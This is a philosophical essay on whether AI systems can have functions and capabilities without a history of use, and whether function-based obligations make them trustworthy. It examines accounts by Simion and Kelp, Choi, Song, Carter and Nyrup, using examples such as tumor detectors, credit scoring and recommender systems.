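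A new copy of a trained model can be excellent at classifying minerals before it has received a single photograph, and it can stay excellent in storage. A person would find it hard to become an expert on minerals without ever examining one, or to stay an expert after decades without practice. We would learn nothing about the copy's ability from its record of use, which is a good reason to want an ahistorical way of describing that ability.

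### Every system is perfect at something

The obvious objection is that every system is suited to indefinitely many tasks. The tumor detector might also be good at finding knots in wood or holes in cheese. The system in Ohlhorst's example is *excellently* suited to its task. Requiring that degree of suitability seems to exclude some tasks, but it doesn't exclude enough of them.

There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to label 20 photographs "yes" or "no". If the detector always gives the same answer to the same photograph, its answers match one of these ways exactly, so it is perfectly suited to sorting the photographs that way, however pointless the result. If excellent performance is enough for a function, everything the detector reliably does is one of its functions, and we can no longer distinguish function from behavior.

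Cummins has a partial defense against trivial functions. Each part of the circulatory system contributes to the noise the system makes, and the heart makes that noise throb, but he doesn't think this explanation supports saying that the heart is for throbbing noisily. An analysis is more interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's capacity and different in kind from it, and that the organization joining the parts is complex. The analysis of the noise does badly on all three criteria, and so does an analysis of how a hot processor helps to warm a server room, since one warm thing is simply warming another. An analysis of how a system flags tumors by means of millions of multiplications does well.

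Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree. More importantly, it doesn't help Ohlhorst, because the detector's pointless sorting of 20 photographs depends on the same complicated organization as its useful work.

Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, describes several replies to the charge that Cummins's definition is too permissive. One is to accept the extra functions and say most aren't worth mentioning. Rain clouds would then have the function of watering crops. Another is to count only contributions to certain capacities, such as survival or the pursuit of a goal. A defender could also require a history of selection or design, but the theory would then no longer be ahistorical.

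A more promising restriction for the mineral case comes from Beverley and colleagues, who require that somebody has, or once had, an interest in a capability's exercise. Geologists have an interest in sorting minerals, but nobody has an interest in the pointless sorting. The geologists don't have to know that a particular system serves their interest. FedEx, for example, provided logistics services for years before it realized that it had a separate logistics capability it could sell. The mineral classifier could likewise have a capability that its owners don't know about.

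The restriction has the odd consequence, though, that identical systems may differ in their capabilities. Beverley and colleagues say that if my door squeaks, a lubricant doesn't have a capability just because it exists somewhere in the world, since my interest extends only to what I can bring about. If the mineral classifier is on a public website, its ability to classify minerals is presumably a capability, because geologists could use it there. But the same ability may not be a capability in an identical copy on a locked server that no geologist can reach. That is awkward for Ohlhorst, on whose account functions are supposed to depend on the system itself.

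The interests also needn't be good ones. On this definition, a patient's brain tumor has capabilities if his enemies want him dead, so calling something a capability doesn't imply that anyone should want it exercised.

Beverley and colleagues wouldn't call the mineral classifier's ability a function in any case, since it doesn't reflect why the system exists. They argue that all functions are capabilities, because organisms have an interest in what their organs do and designers in what their products do. But not all capabilities are functions. A car engine's waste heat can warm the cabin, so producing it is a capability of the engine, but it isn't what the engine is for.

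Bigelow and Pargetter give another reason not to infer functions directly from people's interests. They compare "the function of teeth is to pulp food" with "the function of mists is to make rainbows". People are interested in rainbows, and mists help to make them, but the claim about mists is plainly false.

"Capability" seems a better word than "function" for what the mineral classifier has. "Capability" covers everything that a test of the system could reveal, whereas "function" suggests that the system is *for* classifying minerals, which no test could show. Ohlhorst could accept this change without losing much, because he wants a basis for calling the system excellent, and an unused capability can provide one.

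### Failing at what you cannot do

The hospital's corrupted copy of the tumor detector fails Cummins's condition that *x* is capable of doing *F*, so on his account it has no function and can't malfunction. Anyone who identifies functions with dispositions has the same problem.

Some of Cummins's defenders accept this result. Conley reports that, for Boorse, a can opener that can't open cans may have the typical or intended function of opening them, but it doesn't have that function without qualification. On this view, "malfunctioning" just means lacking a function that we care about.

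Conley's more interesting reply is that an ability always depends on conditions, which we often leave out. A mechanic may say that a carburetor can't mix air and fuel properly but is repairable, which implies that it *can* be brought to mix them properly. She isn't contradicting herself, because she means that it can't do so as it is but could after a repair.

He distinguishes an ability's *triggering conditions*, which set it off, from its *basis conditions*, which a thing must meet to have the ability. We can move a condition, such as having fuel, from one group to the other. An engineer planning tomorrow's launch can say that a rocket with an empty tank is capable of launching, because she counts filling the tank, like pressing the launch button, as part of triggering the launch. If a villain runs for the button, the engineer's supervisor can say that the same rocket is incapable of launching,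 because he now counts fuel as a basis condition.

The two copies of the detector differ in the same way:

- Intact copy: scan → flags
- Corrupted copy: scan + repaired file → flags

Both abilities depend on the same conditions overall, so Conley puts them in one family and says both copies have the function of flagging tumors. A thing malfunctions if it needs triggering conditions beyond those of some privileged ability in the family. The corrupted copy needs a repair as well as a scan, so it malfunctions.

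On Conley's account, the copy can malfunction even if nobody is able to repair it, for example because the hospital has no backup of the file. Beverley and colleagues disagree. They say an old heater keeps its function even if someone encases it in concrete, but loses it if it is broken beyond repair.

Conley's reply shows that malfunction and ahistorical functions are compatible, but it leaves open which conditions to include. A spreadsheet would flag tumors if somebody replaced the entire file with a copy of the detector, but we don't want to call the spreadsheet a malfunctioning tumor detector. Conley says only that we have to choose the list of conditions with care.

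The other question is which ability to treat as privileged. Conley takes no position on what settles this, but his candidates include evolutionary history, designers' intentions, human attitudes and statistics. Any of these might work for the tumor detector, but the mineral classifier has no relevant history or intentions behind it. Statistics might still help if there are many copies. If 999 copies classify 92% of mineral photographs correctly and one classifies only 30% correctly, we could say that one is malfunctioning. If every copy scored 30%, they would all be bad at classifying minerals, but none would be malfunctioning by this standard.

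In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that even explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a notion of normal, proper function as well as a more minimal one, and that neither is Cummins's original notion. If she is right, physiologists need standards of normality to explain how a thing works, so we can't confine those standards to questions about where it came from.

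Nanay avoids the contradiction differently, by not requiring the ability. On his theory, a trait has the function of doing *F* if doing *F* *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. A heart that skips a beat still has the function of pumping, because pumping at that moment would have helped.

If we replace fitness with benefit to the hospital, the corrupted detector keeps its function, because the hospital would benefit if the detector flagged tumors. The hospital would also benefit if its spreadsheets flagged tumors, so the theory needs a limit. Conley describes Nanay's standard as what a thing's counterparts do in *nearby* possible worlds, and a world where one file escaped damage is much nearer than one where spreadsheets flag tumors. But this approach doesn't work for the mineral classifier, because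 in nearby worlds nobody reads its answers and so nobody benefits from them.

The malfunction objection is therefore much stronger against counterfactual functions than against ahistorical theories in general. We can praise a system for an ability that nobody ever selected or wanted, but it is much harder to say that a system malfunctions when it lacks such an ability.

### Three scores for one model

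Even if we attribute only capabilities to a system, not functions, we have to decide which capabilities it already has. Suppose a model labels photographs of 20 equally common minerals, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Test | Accuracy | Parameters changed first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompt | 55% | No |
| Long prompt | 92% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 500 labeled images, then the long prompt | 97% | Yes |

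Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples. On a simple analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it received the stimulus. By this analysis, the 55% and 92% figures both describe dispositions of the original model. They don't conflict, because the prompts differ, just as a glass can be disposed to break on stone but not on carpet.

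The 97% figure is a harder case because the model would reach it after fine-tuning, which changes the model. The philosopher C. B. Martin raised this sort of problem with a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow on contact, but the wire isn't live beforehand. David Lewis described the reverse case, in which a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it sturdy the moment anything strikes it, so the glass wouldn't break even though it is fragile until then.

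In 1997 Lewis proposed a repair: roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the thing kept that property for long enough. If the internal property is the model's set of parameters, the original model has the dispositions behind the 55% and 92% scores but not the one behind the 97% score. It also has the disposition to *become* a 97% classifier if someone trains it on the 500 images.

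Conley's rocket example suggests a more generous answer: we could treat the fine-tuning as one more triggering condition, like filling the tank, and say that the model was capable of 97% all along. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much the images add. If engineers gave the same 500 images to an untrained network of the same design and it reached only 20%, then most of what made 97% possible was already in the original model. If the untrained network also reached 97%, the images would account for nearly all of the improvement. But even the first result would show only that the model was ready to learn, not that it could already classify that well before fine-tuning.

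The two lower scores raise a different problem. Mark Johnston pointed out that a fragile glass is still fragile when someone packs it so that it won't break. The packing *masks* its fragility. Alexander Bird made a similar point about antidotes, which can stop a poison from harming someone without changing the poison. Lewis's repair doesn't cover these cases, because the glass and the poison keep their internal properties and the response still doesn't occur.

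The short prompt could be a mask. If it requires the model to answer with catalog numbers, which the model often mixes up, the model might recognize 92% of the minerals and still score 55%. The long prompt might give too much help. If it includes a page describing all 20 minerals, the 92% shows what the model can do with that page. If it included the answers, even a perfect score would show only that the model can copy them.

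A defender of counterfactual functions can respond that we should test the model in normal conditions, without masks or undue help, but this requires a standard of normal conditions that doesn't come from history, design or use. Ohlhorst doesn't offer one. A company that sells a mineral classifier can tell us which prompt is normal, but nobody can do this for the system in Ohlhorst's example, because nobody has ever used it for minerals or planned to.

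We could give up the search for a single correct figure for the model's ability. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish a disposition's *strength*, how likely it is to show itself in given conditions, from its *robustness*, how wide a range of conditions it shows itself in. Suppose that engineers try 20 prompts, and one long prompt yields 92% accuracy while each of the others yields 55%. A prompt picked at random would have an expected accuracy of about 57%. The model's ability is strong under the long prompt but not robust. Kasirzadeh and McGeer also note that simpler trained systems can fail in conditions that wouldn't trouble a person, so common sense is a poor guide to which conditions to test.

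What we count as the system also matters. According to Beverley and colleagues, the hardware running a program has capabilities, but the program considered as a pattern of code has none. If a company stores the long prompt on that hardware and adds it to every request, the resulting product will classify 92% of such photographs correctly whenever someone uploads them. The product has a robust ability, although the model inside it still depends on that particular prompt.

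Comparison with human skill complicates the verdict on the 97% figure. Kasirzadeh and McGeer hold that skilled people keep adjusting how they work as circumstances change, so readiness to learn is part of the skill. A geologist who improves from 92% to 97% after a day with 500 unfamiliar specimens is exercising a skill she already had. If an AI system noticed its own mistakes, looked for suitable examples and retrained itself, we would have similar reason to count its improvement as part of its ability. But if engineers choose the images and run the training, much of the skill behind the improvement is theirs.

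## Does having a function create obligations that make a system trustworthy?

A hospital can know what its tumor detector is for and still not know whether to trust it. Simion and Kelp connect the two questions by way of obligations. Their argument has five steps:

1. Being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations.
2. AI systems, like other artifacts, have functions.
3. A function brings norms about how the thing should work.
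4. These norms are obligations of the system.
5. So an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the norms that come from its function.

Simion and Kelp first developed step 1 as a general theory of trustworthiness, mainly with people in mind. They treat steps 3 and 4 as one, and much of the criticism concerns the gap between them.

### How trustworthy is trustworthy enough?

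*Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle, 2023) defines a system as *maximally trustworthy* with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligation to do the task. The closer a system comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. The paper explains the strength of a disposition as the probability that someone will act when the obligation applies and conditions are suitable. In its example, Ann and George both usually wash the dishes when they are supposed to, and both may fail to during the Eurovision final. George may also fail to when he is about to finish a book, so he is less trustworthy about the dishes.

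Hardly anyone reaches the maximum, so whether we can call someone trustworthy without qualification depends on a threshold. The context sets it in two steps. It first determines which tasks matter, which Simion and Kelp call breadth, and then how strong the disposition has to be for each of them, which they call depth. Here are two detectors, with the share of tumors that each marks in normal conditions:

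| | Common tumors | Rare tumors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 98% | 60% |
| Detector B | 90% | 90% |

A screening clinic that cares only about common tumors, and wants at least 95% of them marked, can call A trustworthy but not B. A specialist hospital that wants at least 85% of both kinds marked can say the reverse. These judgments are consistent because "trustworthy" has a different threshold in each place. The relevant tasks must also include leaving healthy tissue unmarked, or a program that marked everything would count as perfectly trustworthy.

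Simion and Kelp use the account to explain why guidelines for trustworthy AI list properties such as safety, fairness and explainability. Companies and governments have published many such lists without giving a principle for what belongs on them. Simion and Kelp propose that a property belongs on the list for a kind of system if having it is part of being disposed to meet that kind's obligations. They think a credit-scoring program should probably be explainable, since people who can't get a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. Much of a diagnostic program's working can go unexplained, since patients wouldn't understand it. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi, a critic of the account, calls this unifying explanation a strong reason to accept it.

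The credit example depends on facts about the market, though. Lenders might keep a scoring program only because it predicts who will repay. If giving explanations never helped such programs attract customers or avoid a ban, it isn't one of their etiological functions, however much applicants need explanations.

### Goodwill, virtue and commitment

Annette Baier held that trustworthy people fulfill their commitments out of goodwill toward those who trust them, while merely reliable people may have other motives. She thought this explained why people can betray our trust but not our mere reliance. Nancy Potter considers trustworthiness a virtue, so that a trustworthy person's character is what lets us count on her to take care of what others entrust to her.

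Simion and Kelp reject both accounts for AI because the accounts rely too heavily on human psychology. They argue that a self-driving car can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that we wouldn't withdraw either judgment if we learned that cars have no goodwill. They also cite Simon Blackburn's remark that we often trust people while knowing little about their psychology, supposing only that they have traits that will get the job done.

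Blackburn's remark is about what someone has to know in order to trust. We can trust a surgeon without asking about her motives and still stop trusting her if we learn that she despises her patients. So the remark doesn't show that motives are irrelevant to trustworthiness. The car is a better example, but a follower of Baier will say that cars vary in reliability rather than trustworthiness.

Hawley's commitment account requires less psychology, because avoiding unfulfilled commitments takes caution in making them and diligence in keeping them, but no particular motive. Someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but she never committed to buying it, so the question of her trustworthiness doesn't arise. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, Hawley also thinks the attitude of trust involves judging people's character.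 That part of her view would be hard to extend to software.

Simion and Kelp object to extending Hawley's account mainly because a program can keep every "commitment" in its design and still be a bad detector. They also object that the account only requires avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which a system can do by making none. A self-driving car that took on no commitments and wouldn't drive to City Hall when its passenger asked would break none, but Simion and Kelp consider it less trustworthy than a car that accepts the request and sometimes fails.

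Functions have an advantage here as a source of obligations because a car can't avoid having a function. If cars of its kind are for taking people places, a car that stays put fails to meet an obligation. Hawley could answer that the car is useless rather than untrustworthy, much as a man who never promises anything is no help to his friends but breaks no promises.

Simion and Kelp's definition also has a problem, since a thing without obligations can't fail to meet any. Simion and Willard-Kyle respond that someone with no obligation to do a task can be only trivially trustworthy about it.

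### When history and design conflict

Simion and Kelp argue that a system's etiological norms override its design norms because reliably fulfilling the function comes first for anything that has a function. Working properly by the etiological standard guarantees reliable fulfillment, while working as designed may not. They add that designers tend to build the etiological norms into later versions.

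This is a good reason when a system has the same function by design and by history, and only the method differs. If a program is for finding tumors on both accounts, but its plan prevents it from finding common tumors, the plan has little authority.

This reason doesn't support the override rule when the functions themselves differ. Suppose an app spread because it kept people scrolling, which its users enjoyed at the time, and a new owner redesigns it to close after 20 minutes. By the override rule, the app ought to keep people scrolling, so it fails in this obligation every time it closes on schedule. The priority of reliable fulfillment doesn't justify that verdict, because keeping people scrolling reliably fulfills one function and closing after 20 minutes reliably fulfills the other. Simion and Kelp could say that the redesigned app belongs to a new kind with no history, but the override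 rule includes no test for when a redesign creates a new kind.

Putting reliable fulfillment first can also favor design over history. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to critics that a trustworthy system does its job in the way that its designers intended or selection favored. Imagine that every successful tumor detector so far has compared a patient's new scan with older ones, and an engineer designs one that finds more tumors from a single scan. If reliable fulfillment comes first, the way the new detector was designed to work should take priority over the way earlier ones worked.

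Simion and Kelp could deny any conflict here, because their earlier definition of proper etiological functioning requires only that a thing work in some way that is reliable in normal conditions, and the new detector does. But then the etiological norm requires only reliability at whatever things of this kind have succeeded at, and we still need a reason why past success should determine the task.

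Later designers copy what works because they want their products to fulfill a function, but this gives us no reason to apply one norm rather than another to the versions already on sale.

### A born navigator and an unused GPS

Choi's more serious objection is to step 4. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being whose mind is set on navigating vehicles for her whole life, and whose skill at navigating has kept her alive. She resembles a GPS, which somebody programmed to navigate and which continues to exist because it does so. Yet she has no obligation to navigate. If design and a history of success don't create an obligation for her, it is unclear why they should create one for the GPS.

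Choi considers two premises that might fill the gap in Simion and Kelp's argument. The first is that the GPS has a positive attitude toward navigating well. This would make it rational for the GPS to navigate, but an act can be rational without being obligatory. The second is one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. A GPS might do this by navigating well, but we would still need to know why it is obliged to go on existing. If the answer is that somebody programmed it to benefit people, the argument is circular, because it relies on the claim it was supposed to prove, that design creates obligations.

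A virtue ethicist could say that the GPS lives well by exercising its core capacity. Choi thinks Simion and Kelp can't say this, because they reject Potter's account on the grounds that AI systems may not be able to have virtues.

Kelp and Simion reply that things with functions have an obligation to fulfill them only when they are functioning normally in normal conditions. A GPS that nobody ever installs in a car doesn't violate this obligation, because it isn't in normal conditions. Nor does an installed GPS that nobody uses, because it is in normal conditions but isn't functioning.

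This needs some refinement to deal with broken devices:

| Case | Normal conditions? | Functioning? | Should count as a violation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody installs the GPS | No | No | No |
| Nobody uses the car | Yes | No | No |
| The GPS won't start when the driver turns it on | Yes | No | Yes |
| The GPS starts but plots wrong routes because of a fault | Yes | Not normally | Yes |

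The qualification that exempts the GPS in the unused car also exempts the GPS that won't start, since it isn't functioning either, and even the faulty one, since it isn't functioning *normally*. Kelp and Simion do hold that a heart should function normally, and that it should pump blood when it does. A similar norm for the GPS would have to require it to work normally whenever somebody tries to use it.

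With that addition, we have a sensible description of what a GPS is supposed to do. But the reply doesn't answer Choi's question of why the GPS has an *obligation* to do it. Even when the bioengineered navigator is healthy and in a car on an ordinary road, she has no obligation to devote her life to giving directions. Perhaps her maker's plans don't bind her because, unlike the GPS, she has a life of her own to lead. That would weaken the analogy, but it wouldn't explain why such plans bind the GPS.

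Choi also argues that trustworthiness involves more than obligations. If two devices are equally disposed to navigate but only one is obliged to, the one without the obligation seems at least as trustworthy, since it does more than it has to. Kelp and Simion reply that on two of the three main approaches to supererogation (doing more than duty requires), there is an obligation to do the extra act. When there really is no obligation, they doubt that the extra act affects trustworthiness. For example, a nursery that gives children a sticker every week is no more trustworthy than one that doesn't, though parents may prefer it.

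Simion and Kelp seem right about the nurseries. But both nurseries have a duty to look after children, while Choi's second device has no duty to navigate. Simion and Kelp have to call that device merely reliable. This is consistent, but Choi will find it implausible.

### Hearts and promises

"The heart ought to pump" and "you ought to keep your promise" both set standards that don't depend on what usually happens. If everyone in a town broke promises, they would still be doing wrong, and if an epidemic damaged most people's hearts, those hearts would still be defective.

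The differences between hearts and promises are larger than the similarities. A person can understand that she has made a promise and keep it for that reason. The person she promised can release her from it, and if she breaks it without an excuse, she owes an apology. None of this applies to hearts. Philosophers sometimes mark the difference by distinguishing what ought to be from what someone ought to do. Kelp and Simion frame their reply about the GPS in terms of what "ought to be the case", which suits hearts much better than promises.

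If step 1 is about the kind of obligation a promise creates, and step 4 provides only the kind of norm that applies to a heart, the conclusion doesn't follow. Simion and Kelp can repair the argument by using the weaker sense of "obligation" throughout. Simion and Willard-Kyle offer some support for this by holding that the relevant obligations don't have to be ethical. In their example, a professional thief can be maximally trustworthy at fulfilling contracts to procure illicit goods. But the thief and the client are people who made an agreement, so the example shows that an obligation can be immoral, not that something unable to make or understand an agreement can have one. Simion and Willard-Kyle also say that norms *often* generate obligations, which leaves room for norms that don't, and a heart's norms may be among these.

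The repaired argument is valid, and its conclusion isn't trivial, because even in the weaker sense trustworthiness differs from reliability. A tumor detector may heat its processor more reliably than it finds tumors, but it isn't trustworthy at producing heat, because no norm requires heat. However, the argument also implies that knives, washing machines and hearts can be trustworthy in exactly the same sense, and a trustworthy heart would just be a healthy one. Simion and Kelp state their definition only for AI systems, but the argument doesn't depend on that restriction.

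The weaker sense also leaves out one way that obligations support trust between people. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that if a norm obliges someone to do something, we are entitled to trust them to do it unless we have, or ought to have, reasons not to. For example, we can trust a driver we don't know to stop at a red light. They base this partly on the observation that people generally follow norms even when it somewhat disadvantages them, in part because others honk at them or snub them if they don't.

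The norms for a tumor detector describe how it should work, but they don't make it more likely to work that way, because blame has no effect on it. A hospital therefore needs test results before it trusts a detector. The company that makes the detector does respond to lawsuits and lost sales, so norms might give the hospital some entitlement to trust the company.

### Can a machine betray anyone?

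In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) also considers the people involved. She argues that trustworthiness requires goodwill, so we should look beyond the technology to a whole network that includes designers, companies, and legal and social institutions. The AI technology has to be reliable, and the other agents have to be trustworthy. In a later talk, *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI*, Song (2024) specifies that the designers and companies must keep their commitments out of goodwill, and adds that there must be well-established social systems for using AI.

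Against Simion and Kelp, she argues that people can betray our trust, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. If AI systems can be trustworthy, it seems to follow that they can betray us, which she finds implausible. Kelp and Simion reconstruct the reasoning as follows. If a system is trustworthy, it is permissible, and therefore possible, to trust it. If it is possible to trust it, it can betray us.

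Kelp and Simion reject the first of these claims because a joker could spread misleading evidence that a perfectly trustworthy person is a crook, and then nobody would be permitted to trust that person. This is a fair objection to the general claim, but Song needs only one case in which somebody may trust a trustworthy AI system, with no misleading evidence about it. Kelp and Simion can hardly deny that there could be such a case, because they want their account to explain how trusting AI can be rational.

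Kelp and Simion's other answer is to accept that AI systems can betray us. They use an example of Hawley's in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. We can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but we aren't entitled to demand it, so if he doesn't, we may feel disappointed but not betrayed. They suggest that betrayal corresponds to a normative expectation, which rests on a norm rather than on past behavior. Since an AI system's function gives it norms, we can have normative expectations of it, and in that sense it can betray us.

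A case from Choi's discussion of supererogation counts against this suggestion. Suppose rich people are obliged to give to the poor because giving is right, although the poor have no claim on them. A poor person could then expect donations in the normative sense, but would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if none came. So betrayal seems to require both a norm and somebody who owed us something. A patient whose tumor the detector missed may well feel betrayed, but probably by the hospital or the company, which did owe her something.

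Kelp and Simion also appeal to the way people talk. We say that we trust our own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbor's old one. If trust always involves possible betrayal, and cars can't betray us, people who say this are mistaken, and Song has to explain why. Kelp and Simion also mention the American motto "In God we trust". People who trust God may believe that God's nature rules out betrayal, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't trust God. The motto is better evidence than the car example, because Song can say that "trust" means only reliance when we apply it to cars, but it is hard to say the same about religious trust.

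They also argue that we need an account on which current AI systems can be trustworthy, because if a system diagnoses some cancers better than doctors do, patients who don't trust it may refuse to rely on it and come to harm. But the harm comes from not using the system, and Song's account allows that patients might use it because they have seen its test results and trust the hospital that recommends it.

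Kelp and Simion make two objections to the network account itself. The first is that if we can trust networks, networks must be able to betray us, which they find no more plausible than betrayal by an AI system. This seems unfair to Song, because a network contains people. When a screening service fails a patient, a manager may have hidden a fault or a company may have lied about its tests.

The second objection is more damaging. A network can treat a group of people unjustly even if all its members have perfect goodwill and all its machines are reliable. For example, a detector might be equally accurate for everyone and the staff might all be kind, but if only clinics in rich districts have the detector, poorer patients learn of their tumors later. Song's 2023 account implies that we can and should trust this network, which Kelp and Simion think is wrong. The later requirement that social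 systems be well established helps only if unjust systems don't count as well established, but injustices are often well established.

Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, rethink the network account with what they call a "lexical threshold-based" analysis of utility. In general, a lexical threshold is a minimum that an option must reach before its other benefits count. Setting such a minimum for justice would answer the objection, because no amount of reliability or goodwill could then make up for the missing clinics.

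Kelp and Simion would find it harder to add such a minimum to their account, because they hold that all of an AI system's obligations must come from its function. Carter (2023) argues in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* that this reliance on functions has unwelcome consequences for systems that, unlike a cancer detector, do something other than represent the world.

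## Can a system fulfill its function and still be untrustworthy?

When a tumor detector fulfills its function, patients benefit. Carter thinks Simion and Kelp's account works for such systems but not for many others. He accepts, unlike Choi, that functions give AI systems obligations, but he doubts that meeting those obligations always makes a system trustworthy.

His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of function. A system fulfills a *representational* function by getting the facts right. The tumor detector has this kind of function, as does FaceNet, a program that identifies faces in photographs. A system fulfills a *practical* function by producing a result. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode succeeds if the code it writes solves the problem. YouTube's recommender, which suggests what to watch next, succeeds if people keep watching and so see more advertisements.

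Carter asks which functions create the obligations that matter for trustworthiness, and he finds trouble either way:

- If all functions do, a recommender that reliably keeps people watching is maximally trustworthy, even if it does so by promoting conspiracy theories.
- If only representational functions do, the recommender isn't trustworthy, but neither is AlphaCode, however useful its code.

Suppose a viewer would watch a documentary about vaccines for four minutes and a conspiracy video about them for nine. On the first option, the recommender must suggest the conspiracy video to meet its obligation. The second option avoids this result, but it puts a useful coding program in the same class as a harmful recommender.

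It is also unclear whether the second option excludes the recommender. In *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023) describe YouTube's system as choosing videos by predicting how long the user will watch them. Such a prediction can be accurate or inaccurate, so the recommender's practical task includes a representational one, which it may perform very well.

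Chatbots are hard to classify too. In 2023, Carter argued that ChatGPT had no representational function, because its training favored fluent conversation over accuracy wherever the two conflicted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and user approval among the many things the company considers when it rewards answers in training. A system trained on all of these probably has both representational and non-representational functions.

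### Accurate on average

Rune Nyrup, another of Simion and Kelp's commentators, has a case that the restriction to representational functions can't handle at all. Lenders use credit-scoring programs to predict who will repay a loan, which is a matter of getting the facts right. Here are two such programs, with invented figures for how often each one predicts correctly:

| | 9,500 majority applicants | 500 minority applicants | All 10,000 |
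| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program A | 95% | 70% | 93.75% |
| Program B | 93% | 93% | 93% |

A lender that wants to lose as little money as possible will probably keep program A, since it makes 75 fewer mistakes overall. But program A misjudges 150 of the minority applicants, while program B misjudges 35. Nyrup points out that this can happen even when the training data are accurate and representative. A program may achieve the highest overall accuracy by learning the patterns of the majority closely and treating a small group as noise. Under some conditions, it is mathematically impossible to improve the predictions for the minority without lowering overall accuracy.

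If programs like A stay in use because of their overall accuracy, then overall accuracy is their etiological function. It may also be all that their designers intended. So program A meets its obligations better than program B, although it is the sort of system that makes people call for trustworthy AI. Simion and Kelp say that AI systems should be just, but only insofar as justice is part of the way of functioning that explains why such systems continue to exist, which it isn't for program A.

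Nyrup's other main case is recommender systems, including those that recommend products or songs. Companies design these systems to increase engagement and sales, and keep using them because they do. But a recommender may succeed by encouraging compulsive use or by showing people things that make them angry.

One could try to avoid these results by finding an extra function that the systems fail to fulfill. For example, many designers want their recommenders to avoid polarizing people. Nyrup answers that other designers don't care, and that adding this function can make the results worse. Suppose a company designs one recommender to hold people's attention without polarizing them, and a second only to hold their attention. The first reduces polarization only a little, so it fails at one of its functions. The second fulfills its only function, so it comes out as more trustworthy. But the first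 should come out as more trustworthy, since even a small reduction in polarization is an improvement.

The extra function might instead come from history, if people prefer unbiased systems and this preference helps explain why such systems survive. Nyrup doubts this, because widespread concern about bias is recent and may not have slowed the spread of AI. He also thinks this account is circular, because a theory of trustworthiness should explain which systems deserve trust, and this one would rely on whatever makes people trust them.

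The charge of circularity isn't quite fair. Knives also survive partly because people trust them to cut, and this doesn't seem to make their function mysterious. But people can check whether a knife cuts, whereas applicants can rarely check whether a credit score is fair. As Nyrup says, a kind of system could survive because it convinces people that it is unbiased, whether or not it is. Its etiological function would then be to convince them.

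He thinks Simion and Kelp went wrong by starting from simple tools. A knife helps the person who has to trust it, so a knife that works properly is usually one its user can trust. But a recommender system may serve a company in ways that harm its users.

Simion and Kelp could respond that an effect has to benefit a system's users to be its function, so keeping people hooked wouldn't qualify. But this response doesn't cover the credit-scoring program, because its user is the lender, who does benefit. The applicants never chose the program and have to live with its mistakes.

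### How far recommenders lead people astray

Carter calls YouTube's recommender a known source of conspiratorial content. He relies partly on *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Mark Alfano and others. According to Schellingerhout and colleagues, the paper found that following recommendations from searches on certain topics led to a substantial share of conspiracy videos.

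Schellingerhout and colleagues ran a test in May 2021 with 20 automated accounts, each of which watched 15 videos. Five accounts watched only ordinary videos. The rest watched conspiracy videos. Some of these accounts picked the videos at random, some picked from the suggestions beside the current video, and some picked from the suggestions on their homepage. The accounts that picked at random received 3.8 times as many conspiracy recommendations as the five that watched ordinary videos, and those that picked from their homepage received 6.3 times as many. Four to six videos were enough to produce a lasting difference, and the pattern was much harder to reverse than to create.

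But these accounts sought out conspiracy videos, so the test shows that the recommender quickly gave them more of what they watched, but it doesn't show that the recommender draws in people who had no such interest. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes research that traces extreme viewing mainly to subscriptions and links from outside YouTube.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change what people believe. They built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose each new video from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same political side as the last video, while others got two from each side. The slanted suggestions changed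 which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on opinions about gun control or the minimum wage. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or didn't, and again the effects were minimal.

Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects from years of watching, effects on a few vulnerable people or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's system. Hostile content may also affect polarization more than one-sided content does. An expert commenting on a new experiment told Science Media Centre Spain that changing how much animosity people see measurably affects polarization, while changing only the political slant often does little. The experiment ran during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

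The evidence therefore supports a weaker description of YouTube than Carter's. His argument doesn't need the stronger one, because a theory of trustworthiness should also be correct about a hypothetical recommender that does keep people watching by misleading them. But we can't test the theory against YouTube's actual recommender, as an obvious case of untrustworthy AI, without saying which of the recommender's effects we mean.

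### Trustworthy to do what?

In their reply, Kelp and Simion agree that AlphaCode should be able to count as trustworthy, so they allow practical functions to create obligations. They also accept what this implies for the recommender. They say their theory is mainly about whether a system is trustworthy to do a particular thing. If the recommender is as strongly disposed as possible to keep people watching, it is maximally trustworthy to do that. It isn't trustworthy to prevent conspiracy theorizing or to do what is morally right, because it has no such functions.

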